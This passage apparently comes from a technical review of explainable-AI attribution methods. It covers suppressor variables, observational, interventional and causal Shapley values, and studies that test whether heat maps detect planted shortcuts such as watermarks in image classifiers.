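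An explanation can be faithful to the model or to the data, a distinction Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Someone whose bank has refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model reached that result, so features the model doesn't use are irrelevant. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug cares little about any particular model, since many models may fit the data equally well. The distinction also applies to surrogates, simple models that researchers fit to a network's predictions to explain the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that matched a network closely but predicted the real target worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

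### Suppressors

The disagreement is sharpest for suppressors, such as the pixel that lets a model subtract a watermark from another pixel. Let the label z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be noise that is independent of z. A model receives two features:

x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d

The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly. If d is normally distributed with variance 1, the sign of x₁ alone predicts the label correctly 84% of the time, and x₂ alone does so 50% of the time. A model that uses x₁ − x₂ is always right. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of x₁, although x₂ alone does not help predict the label.

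The weight can be larger still. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a version in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier weights them in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature. If we ranked the features by weight and kept only the top one, we would keep the suppressor.

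Wilming and colleagues derived what many explanation methods return for this problem. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP give the suppressor a non-zero score. So do permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the rise in error, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around one input. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would change the decision, and here it also alters x₂.

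The methods that give x₂ a score of zero all use statistics of the data. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the simple example the output is z, which is independent of d, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

### Must an important feature be associated with the label?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that methods which credit suppressors are unfit for most of their intended uses. They base this on the statistical association property. A method has the property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the label. It may leave out features that are associated. The argument has four premises:

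1. People use explanations to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to decide what to change in order to alter an outcome.
2. All these uses take for granted that an important feature is associated with the label.
3. A suppressor has no association with the label.
4. Many popular methods mark suppressors as important.

Those methods therefore can't reliably serve these purposes. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts for age. A doctor who sees age marked as important may conclude that older people are at greater risk, or reject the model because she knows that they aren't.

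Wilming and colleagues' formulas show that popular methods credit suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) qualifies the claim that a suppressor has no association with the label. The suppressor is independent of the label on its own but becomes dependent on it once x₁ is known. Someone who has measured x₁ learns a great deal about z by also measuring x₂.

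The weakest premise is that every use of an explanation assumes an association with the label. It is convincing for scientific discovery and for changing outcomes, since altering a suppressor does not change the label. But people often check a model to find out when it will fail. Suppose a hospital uses the model x₁ − x₂, and its instrument for x₂ starts recording unrelated noise d′ with the same variance. The output becomes z + d − d′, and accuracy falls from 100% to 76%, which is worse than using x₁ alone. An explanation that left out x₂ would hide the cause of this failure, which is the main reason to think a faithful explanation has to report the suppressor.

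Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" x₂ at all, because the model's output is statistically independent of x₂. They add that intervening on x₂ in such an example wouldn't change the output. That is true if the intervention happens in the world and also changes x₁, but not if only the model's input changes. As a patient grows older, her blood pressure rises, and the model's adjustment for age cancels the rise. If a clerk types the wrong age into the form, the blood pressure stays the same, so the prediction changes. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates an object's real features from an algorithm's inputs for this reason, and an explanation of the model concerns the inputs.

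The same distinction affects how people evaluate explanations. Removing the suppressor x₂ makes the model less accurate, so methods that credit suppressors do better on faithfulness scores based on removing features. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a failure of the scores. It is a failure if the explanation is supposed to identify features associated with the label, but the scores correctly reflect the model's dependence on x₂.

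Interactions pose a separate problem for the association requirement. In Eisenstein's balanced toy reviews, the verb and the description were both causal, but neither predicted the label on its own, so the requirement would forbid a method from marking either as important. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a set of image benchmarks, uses a wider condition that also admits features associated with the label "by construction". In one of its tasks, each of two shapes is brighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether they match. Under both labels, each shape is bright as often as it is dark, so its pixels count as important only under the wider condition.

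Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several correct kinds of explanation. A developer who wants to remove unused features needs a list of every feature the model uses, including suppressors. A regulator who finds that a hiring model has a non-zero weight on sex needs to know what sex contributes. The model may be relying on a correlation between sex and job performance, or it may be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature. An explanation that left sex out would not help her tell which. The association requirement is therefore reasonable for an explanation of the data, with an exception for interactions, but too strict for an explanation of the model.

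### Dividing credit between correlated features

Shapley values can serve either description, depending on what happens to the features that are left out. To compute a feature's average contribution, the method needs a value v(S) for the model's output when only the features in a set S are known. There are two common choices:

observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

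The observational version averages the output over examples that share the known values. The interventional version inserts the known values into the model and draws the remaining inputs from their usual distribution, ignoring any correlation with the known ones. Many papers call the two versions conditional and marginal. Lundberg and Lee proposed the observational version but approximated it with the interventional one because it was easier to compute.

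Take the 10,000 papers, and a classifier that returns 1 for a paper with a tool and 0 for a paper without one. Half of the papers have a tool, as do 74% of those with a banner. For a paper with both features, the values are:

| Known features | Observational v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tool | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Banner | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the observational version, the banner contributes 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after the tool, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.12. The tool contributes 0.50 if it comes first and 0.26 if it comes second, so its value is 0.38. In the interventional version, the tool gets 0.50 and the banner gets 0. Both pairs add up to 0.50, the difference between the model's output for this paper and its average output.

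Janzing and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the unused feature is a perfect copy of the used one. The observational version splits the credit equally between the two. They conclude that the observational version is the wrong way to drop features from a model, and that it is a mistake to try to "improve" SHAP by approximating that version more closely.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to the observational version of Shapley values for a similar reason. Their Dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features, but the observational version gave the other seven some credit too. An auditor checking that a model doesn't use a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does. They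 also found that when the observational version is computed directly from the training examples, a tiny amount of added noise can make it give all the features equal credit. This happens when the noise gives every patient a unique value for every feature, because any one value then identifies the patient.

The usual objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. If banners appeared only on papers with tools, this version would still test the classifier on a paper with a banner but no tool, where the output might be erratic. The problem matters less for planted features, because the designer can print such a page and check how the classifier responds.

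Chen and colleagues tested each version on a task that suited it. In one task, they trained a logistic regression on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the other version's ranking. This was almost guaranteed for a logistic regression, because a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in log-odds from replacing it with its average. The result shows that interventional scores describe the bank's model, but not that an applicant who made the changes would be more likely to repay.

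For the other task, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to one feature in a correlated group and none to the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because it gave some credit to genes the lasso had left out. But the interventional ranking did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. The observational computation took six hours and fitting the elastic net took seconds, so when the goal is to describe the data, changing the model can be easier than changing the explanation method.

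Researchers still disagree about which version should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version standard and doesn't consider the other. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes methods that vary a feature independently of the others as true to the model, and conditional methods as true to the data. Permutation importance involves the same choice. The software package *xplainfi* (2026) implements several such scores and describes them as measures of reliance under a particular intervention, which are not equivalent to general measures of statistical dependence.

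Observational Shapley values also credit suppressors, so "true to the data" is a generous description of them. In the earlier example, suppose z = 1 and d = −1, so that x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. Knowing either feature alone doesn't change the expected label, but knowing both reveals it, so each gets half the credit. The observational version can therefore credit a feature the model ignores and a feature that is independent of the label.

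### What cc-Shapley adds

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace the credit for suppressors to collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, as x₁ is caused by z and d. Its causes may be independent, but they become correlated among examples that share a value of the collider. Their illustration is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose G depends on carbohydrate intake C, on whether the patient has diabetes (Y is 1 or 0), and on noise U:

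G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, C averages 60, and U has a standard deviation of 10. A glucose reading of 140 implies a 93% chance of diabetes if C was 60, but only about 2% if C was 100, because the large breakfast accounts for the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. A reader could easily conclude that the breakfast protects against the disease.

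Causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley, still observe the feature whose importance is in question, but set the other features by intervention. The contribution of feature Xⱼ in the context S is

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and the method averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose level from outside cuts its link to breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer provides any information about diabetes and gets a score of zero. Knowing the breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, and that benefit now counts towards glucose. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open causal path to the label, either direct or through a common cause, gets zero. The method thus satisfies the association requirement without looking at each feature in isolation.

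Earlier causal versions of Shapley values don't achieve this. One intervenes on both the feature being scored and the context. Since glucose is an effect of diabetes, setting it can't change who has the disease, so that version gives every feature zero. Another applies causal reasoning to the model's output and still gives breakfast a negative score.

In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of type 2 diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values associated it with a lower risk. cc-Shapley correctly associated it with a higher risk. Martin and Haufe also analysed measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations are known. One of them, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target on its own. Ordinary Shapley values gave it a mixed or negative relevance, while cc-Shapley kept the association positive.

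For the suppressor input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the three kinds of Shapley value are:

| Version | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Observational | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The interventional version gives the suppressor, x₂, all the credit, because x₁ is at its average and only x₂ moves the output away from zero. cc-Shapley gives x₂ none, but its scores no longer add up to the difference between the output and the average. The last row assumes that x₂ is a cause of x₁. If a hidden source of noise affected both, setting x₂ would break its link to the noise, and x₁ would get zero as well. Martin and Haufe assume there are no such hidden causes.

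The cc-Shapley method removes collider bias but not every misleading correlation. In the 10,000 papers, observing a banner raises the probability that a paper is well-cited by 0.30, or by 0.07 if the designer has given the paper a tool. For a paper with both a banner and a tool, the banner's cc-Shapley value is therefore about 0.19, although printing a banner has no effect on the label. The value is also the same for a classifier that ignores the banner as for one that uses only the banner, because the formula uses the label, not the classifier's output.

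cc-Shapley also requires a causal graph, which a designer of synthetic data has but most practitioners don't. The number of contexts grows rapidly with the number of features, and each one requires two fitted models. Images present a further difficulty because a given pixel may show an animal in one photograph and the sky in the next, so it has no fixed place in a causal graph.

### Does the network use what the designer planted?

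Tests with synthetic data often train a network, assume that it learned the intended rule, and count an explanation as correct if it highlights the features in that rule. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that training does not guarantee that the network learns the intended rule. For example, a network can identify a square by its corners alone. In one of their datasets, the designed features were objects in the centre of the image and at its edge, but a network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An accurate heat map for that network would leave out the centre, and so would score lower if judged against the designed features.

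A recent experiment by two Bank of England employees, described in *Explainability in machine learning*, has this problem. Cickovic and Serafino generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features in which the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model and compared the rankings from four explanation methods with the true weights. With independent features, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. With mostly weak correlations between features (a median of about 0.20), the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. They attribute the drop to the explanation methods, but a random forest can base some of its decisions on features merely correlated with those in the rule, and a faithful explanation of that forest would then disagree with the true weights.

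One partial remedy is to penalise only credit that falls outside the designed features. Clark, Wilming and Haufe note that a model may need only some of the designed pixels, and include a score that measures the share of total credit falling on the designed pixels. This score doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving out some of those pixels, but it still penalises an accurate explanation of a model that relies on something outside the design.

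A better remedy is to measure what the trained classifier relies on. The designer can add or remove the banner and rerun the classifier, or reassign the labels so that only a classifier that uses the banner can exceed a known accuracy. Either test can show that the banner affects the output, but not what the correct score is for each of its pixels or that the classifier uses nothing else.

Zhang and colleagues instead set the network's weights by hand. Their main network reports which of several known colours covers the most pixels. It is built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a whole number x, the expression

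ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 if it isn't. Subtracting the result for i = 5 from the result for i = 4 gives a detector for the number 5. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, recognise one exact colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of a given colour affects the count equally, so a correct map should give them all the same score. Pixels of the competing colours should count against the answer.

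Trained networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, which can include images that an explanation method has altered. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour outside the design and feed into the count through random connections. If a method fills a removed patch with such a colour, the output changes for reasons unrelated to what the patch originally contained.

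A designer who sets a network's weights by hand knows which pixels it uses without inferring this from experiments. A method that gives wrong scores for such a simple network is hard to trust on a complicated one. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the network was never trained and its computation may be unlike anything that training produces. The test also can't show whether a method gives a conspicuous feature more credit than a trained network's reliance on it justifies. To test that, a designer has to train networks on planted features and measure separately how much the networks rely on them.

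## Tests of feature attribution with planted signals

The case that made attribution look like a way to detect shortcuts involved a feature that was in the data by accident. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately on the test set.

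For some photographs, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave different heat maps for the two classifiers. The network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a photographer's source tag in the lower left corner. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly reduced the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". They had chosen these edits based on the heat map, and the results established that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag.

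They also searched for shortcuts by shrinking the heat maps to a common size and automatically grouping similar ones. For horses, this produced four groups: a horse and rider, a tag in a portrait photograph, a tag in a landscape photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment. For aeroplanes, it revealed that the neural network was using the padding added at the edges to make each photograph square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heat maps themselves. An edit again confirmed the finding, since changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

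Later work drew stronger conclusions from heat maps alone. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an explanation for a single test image can, in the extreme case, expose a classifier's reliance on the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a similar experiment with another network and a version of LRP that estimates uncertainty. The watermark stood out in the heat map of one horse photograph, and the paper treats this as confirmation that the network relied on it.

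But a single map would look the same if LRP tended to highlight bright, sharp-edged text whatever the model used. The first network's map is some evidence against this, because it barely highlighted the tag in the same photograph. However, LRP needs different rules for Fisher vectors and neural networks, and those rules could explain why the maps differed. A proper control would keep the type of model and the explanation method the same and change only whether the model had learned to use the tag.

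### Features the model should be using

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a shortcut by pasting every dog onto a bamboo forest and every bird onto a sky, then trained a small convolutional network on the resulting images. The network predicted the paired animal for 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had clearly learned to use the backgrounds.

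One test compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that gave all the credit to the background. It used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, which equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

A more lenient comparison, in which the mask was weighted by the attribution map of a background without an animal, gave scores from 0.78 to 0.98. A high score therefore shows mainly that the map of the background changes little when an animal is in front of it. A method that only traced the bamboo stems could also score well. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to an image, had the highest score on the lenient comparison (0.98) and the second lowest on the strict one (0.075).

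The masks are also open to doubt. Zhou and colleagues found that a model could do well on this benchmark using the animal alone. They add that a background with a dog-shaped hole reveals the dog's outline, so a map that highlights only the background doesn't prove that the network ignored the dog.

The 2020 study also tested whether people could use the maps. Its 54 participants played quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for sale. With maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on image backgrounds. Most participants said the second model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. They were more decisive about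 a model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but they judged it mostly by its predictions.

Zhou and colleagues first reassigned the labels at random, so that a model could predict them accurately only by using the planted feature. They trained 100 networks, each on two similar bird species, and altered the images of one class in one of five ways: blurring the edges, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise in a stripe, or printing a small text watermark. About 70% of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, the researchers measured how much of a map's total attribution fell within the region that the alteration could affect, expecting almost all of it to fall there.

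None of the five methods did this consistently. The best, a gradient-based version of SHAP, put an average of 69% of the credit in the right region when that region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods were often better at showing that a network had used the presence of a watermark than the absence of one. If only one class has watermarks, an empty corner is evidence for the other class, so a correct map should be able to highlight that corner too.

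The target of nearly 100% is probably too strict for some of the alterations. A network may detect that the centre of a photograph is unusually dark by comparing it with the edges, in which case a faithful map would attribute some importance to the edges. The watermark is a fairer test because a network can detect it without using the rest of the image.

Two further experiments tested whether an alteration got more credit when the networks relied on it more. In the first, a network had to rely more on the alteration as it became more accurate during training, so the alteration's share of the credit should have risen. Only SHAP with watermarks showed this clearly. In the second, Zhou and colleagues preserved each label with probability r, so that the original features kept some of their connection with the label. They calculated that the alteration should then get at least 1.5 − r of the Shapley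 credit for a nearly perfect classifier's accuracy, or at least 80% at r = 0.7. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but the scores from most other combinations of method and alteration did not.

They also varied how visible the alterations were while keeping the affected regions the same, for example by printing watermarks in letters from 7 to 15 pixels high. SHAP assigned higher attribution to larger watermarks, although the networks relied just as much on the small ones. The other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend.

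### Attention and rationales

For text, Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a model's internal summary of a passage. People often treat these weights as explanations. In the simplest test, the researchers gave each beer review a random label and made all its articles either "a" or "the", depending on the label. The models were more than 97% accurate, so they must have been using the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, got only 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs.

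In the test with informative articles in one half of a review and uninformative ones in the other, the attention weights were erratic and did not show which articles mattered. When the informative articles came first, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs. When they came second, they received 12.0%, slightly less than the uninformative articles.

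Rationale models did better. One part of these models selects words from a review, and another part classifies the review from those words alone. In the simplest test, the models selected the articles almost perfectly, except for one that tended to pick the first few words of each review. With two kinds of articles, they still selected almost only articles, though the models trained by reinforcement learning missed some informative articles and included uninformative ones. The design guarantees that a prediction depends only on the selected words, but some of those words may have no effect on it.

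Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model. The developer trains a model that has to use a known feature, such as a watermark, and checks that the method finds it. This catches methods that miss features the model uses, but a method that highlighted every watermark, whether or not the model used it, would also pass.

### False alarms and unknown artifacts

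In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also tested for false alarms. They used knee X-rays, dog photographs, and hand X-rays, which the model sorted into five age groups. In each dataset, they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class.

To measure reliance, they added the planted signal to images that a model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the model switched to the marked class. They classed a model as relying on the signal if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. They then gave images with the tag to both kinds of model, and measured the structural similarity between each map and a mask that highlighted only the tag. The table shows the averages.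 Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network.

| Method | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: normal model | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
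| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the model did not rely on it. For the hand X-rays, all four methods scored higher on the models that relied on the tag, but a user with only one model and one map cannot make this comparison. The methods mostly missed the blur, even in models that relied on it, scoring between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand X-rays.

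Engineers who don't know about a tag may also look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps from the two kinds of model on unmarked images. If the maps were alike, they would not reveal the faulty model. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. Those lower scores are hard to interpret because two sound models might also produce different maps, so a difference alone might not help an engineer find the fault.

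The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. One of them, TCAV, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied those as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it missed the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between models that relied on a planted signal and normal ones. With so few concepts, this is weak evidence that the results for the two groups of models were the same.

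The other kind ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. If the model relied on the tag, more of the top-ranked examples for a tagged test image also had the tag. A common check on such rankings is whether the top examples belong to the same class as the test image. But models with shortcuts did better on this check, so it could make a faulty model look more trustworthy.

Finally, 200 people rated models in a similar way to the participants in the 2020 study. The researchers told only one group about the possible planted signals. The table gives the median ratings for a model that relied on a planted signal.

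| Explanation | Not told about the signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the model. The explanations had some effect, since participants without one rated the same model 4, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying it. About half of the participants had never trained a model, so experienced engineers might do better.

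The results may differ for text. Adebayo and colleagues report that Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with planted shortcuts in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* Bastings and colleagues found that how well a method worked depended on the task, the kind of shortcut and other properties of the dataset.

### The watermark as a shortcut and as noise

The normal models in the 2022 study were trained on images without planted tags. A map that highlighted a tag might have been correctly showing that the unfamiliar object affected the model's output. Clark and colleagues controlled for this by training models on their balanced set of cat and dog photographs, in which the watermark was present but did not help distinguish cats from dogs.

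Their performance tests had already shown that models trained on the correlated set, where most watermarks were on dogs, used the watermark as a shortcut, and that models trained on the balanced set did not. If heat maps can detect shortcuts, they should assign much more importance to the watermark for models trained on the correlated set than for those trained on the balanced set.

To check, Clark and colleagues made a copy of each of 1,440 test photographs with the watermark and one without. They applied five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP (called ε and αβ), and deconvolution, which is closely related to guided backpropagation. For LRP, they used the same settings as in the horse study. They ignored the signs of the scores and calculated

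relative importance = (average score of the watermark's pixels) / (average score of all pixels)

A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels got no more credit than the rest. Cat photographs with a watermark had these averages:

| Method | Correlated in training | Balanced in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
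| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

In cat photographs without a watermark, the same pixels scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Across all three training sets, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in relative importance. Whether the watermark had been correlated or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied between photographs.

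Even a perfect method would give the watermark's pixels more credit in marked photographs, because a model that uses the watermark can respond to it only when it is there. The first figure is therefore not a fault in itself. The problem is that the credit was almost as high for models whose training gave no basis for associating the watermark with dogs.

The figure of 2% to 3% slightly understates the effect of training because it includes the unmarked photographs, where all the scores were close to 1. Adding the watermark to a cat photograph raised the Integrated Gradients score by 0.78 for the correlated models and 0.69 for the balanced ones, a difference of 13%. With LRP-αβ, the score rose by 1.10 for the correlated models and 0.79 for the balanced ones, a difference of 39%. The maps therefore contain some information about what the models learned, but an engineer who gets a score of 1.89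 can't tell that a model without the shortcut would have given 1.72.

Attribution to the watermark was highest for models trained on photographs without watermarks. Some of this attribution may be correct, because these models performed worse on photographs with watermarks. The comparison between the correlated and balanced models is therefore more important.

Even the balanced models may have used the watermark as a suppressor, in which case an accurate map would assign it some importance. So the experiment is strong evidence that these maps can't identify a shortcut, but weaker evidence that they misrepresent what the model uses. Clark and colleagues could have tested the second claim with the same pairs of photographs, by comparing each map with the change in the model's output when the watermark was added, but they report only how well the models performed on whole test sets.

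### Bright pixels and black baselines

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect salience. For comparison, they applied an edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, to the same photographs. It gave the watermark in cat photographs a relative importance of 1.79, about the same as most attribution methods did. Pixel brightness alone gave 1.40.

The watermark was both bright and sharp-edged. To separate the two properties, a repeat of the experiment used inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the lightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The inversion preserved the edges and the information in the photographs, and newly trained models did equally well. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra credit, which suggests that they respond to edges. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, however, adding a watermark now lowered the score of its pixels. The same happened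 with Integrated Gradients for the correlated and balanced models.

The formula for Integrated Gradients explains much of this reversal. It multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and a baseline, which is zero by default. If the watermark lightens a pixel from 0.5 to 0.9 and the average gradient has size 1 throughout, the pixel's score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With inverted values, the same pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.1, so its score falls. LRP-ε has a similar dependence because it divides credit among pixels according to their contributions to the next layer, which depend on their values.

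A baseline of zero is a black image in the usual encoding and a white one in the inverted encoding. The two maps therefore show attributions relative to different images, and both could be faithful. A pale watermark differs greatly from black but very little from white. But few users would expect a shortcut's appearance in the map to depend on how the file stores its colours.

The experiment with darkened animals and lightened vehicles gave similar results. In the correlated set, darkness was as informative as lightness, and the models relied heavily on both. Clark and colleagues measured how much credit each method assigned to lightness compared with hue and saturation. Four of the five methods assigned lightness more credit in lightened images and less in darkened ones, regardless of which set the model was trained on.

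Deconvolution was the exception. For the models trained on correlated images, it attributed slightly more importance to lightness in both darkened and brightened images than in normal ones, and it showed no noticeable difference for the other models. A method that responds to what the model has learned should produce this pattern. But in the watermark experiment, it barely distinguished between the correlated and balanced models, so a method that works for one planted feature may not work for another.

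### How far the conclusion reaches

The balanced control changes how we should interpret earlier successes such as the horse study. There, the tag was conspicuous and the classifier relied on it, so a method would have highlighted it whether it detected reliance or just conspicuous text. Clark and colleagues kept the watermark equally conspicuous but varied whether it was a shortcut, and the maps hardly changed. The finding that the horse classifier relied on the tag still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by cutting and pasting the tag, but it isn't good evidence that LRP can tell a shortcut from a harmless mark.

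The broader claim that attribution is largely independent of the model goes further than the evidence. One reason is that ignoring the signs of the scores can hide a difference between models. Suppose a watermark has two pixels. In one model, both score +2 for "dog", and in another, they score +2 and −2. The average absolute score is 2 in both models, but together the pixels add 4 to the first model's "dog" score and nothing to the second's. Clark and colleagues did not test whether the signed totals could separate the correlated models from the balanced ones.

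They used default settings on purpose, because a user looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't know the right feature and so can't choose settings that make a method highlight it. This is a good reason to test the defaults, but the results could change with another baseline. For example, Zhou and colleagues' version of SHAP used the test images as its baseline instead of a black image, and the credit it gave watermarks did rise as the networks came to rely on them.

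The five methods are also less varied than they seem, because all of them work backwards through the network and three depend directly on the pixel values. LIME and other methods that hide parts of the image might behave differently. All the models were small networks with three convolutional layers, although the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms with larger networks too.

Clark and colleagues also did not vary how conspicuous the watermark was. Zhou and colleagues did, and found a consistent effect only for SHAP with watermarks. If salience controlled every map, we would expect the other methods to assign higher attribution to larger watermarks too. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in their networks, settings and planted features. But salience probably matters more for some methods than for others.

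Good evidence supports the narrower conclusion that when an unsigned map made with default settings highlights a bright watermark, the user still doesn't know whether the model treats the watermark as a sign of the label. Clark and colleagues also warn that earlier benchmarks may have overrated attribution methods by planting features that stand out, such as artificial lesions in medical images. They recommend planting features that blend in with the rest of the image.

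### Least-core attribution

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) addresses a different problem, caused by how Shapley values average over contexts. The paper studies "contextual distractors", image regions that lower a class's score when the rest of the image is visible but may raise it when little else is.

As an invented example, consider a photograph of a cat with a red marker in the corner. The model's score for "cat" depends on which parts are visible:

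| Visible parts | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Marker | 2 |
| Head or body | 3 |
| Marker, and head or body | 5 |
| Head and body | 10 |
| Everything | 8 |

The marker adds 2 on its own, adds 2 next to one part of the cat, and subtracts 2 when the whole cat is visible. The Shapley value gives these three situations equal weight, so the marker gets (2 + 2 − 2)/3, or about 0.67. Its score is positive even though the model would be more confident without it.

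The least core is another way to divide the total, also taken from game theory. It requires each group of parts to receive nearly as much credit as the group achieves alone:

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every group S

Here x(S) is the group's total credit, v(S) is the model's score when only that group is visible, and ε is the smallest shortfall that makes a solution possible. All the credits must add up to the score of the full image.

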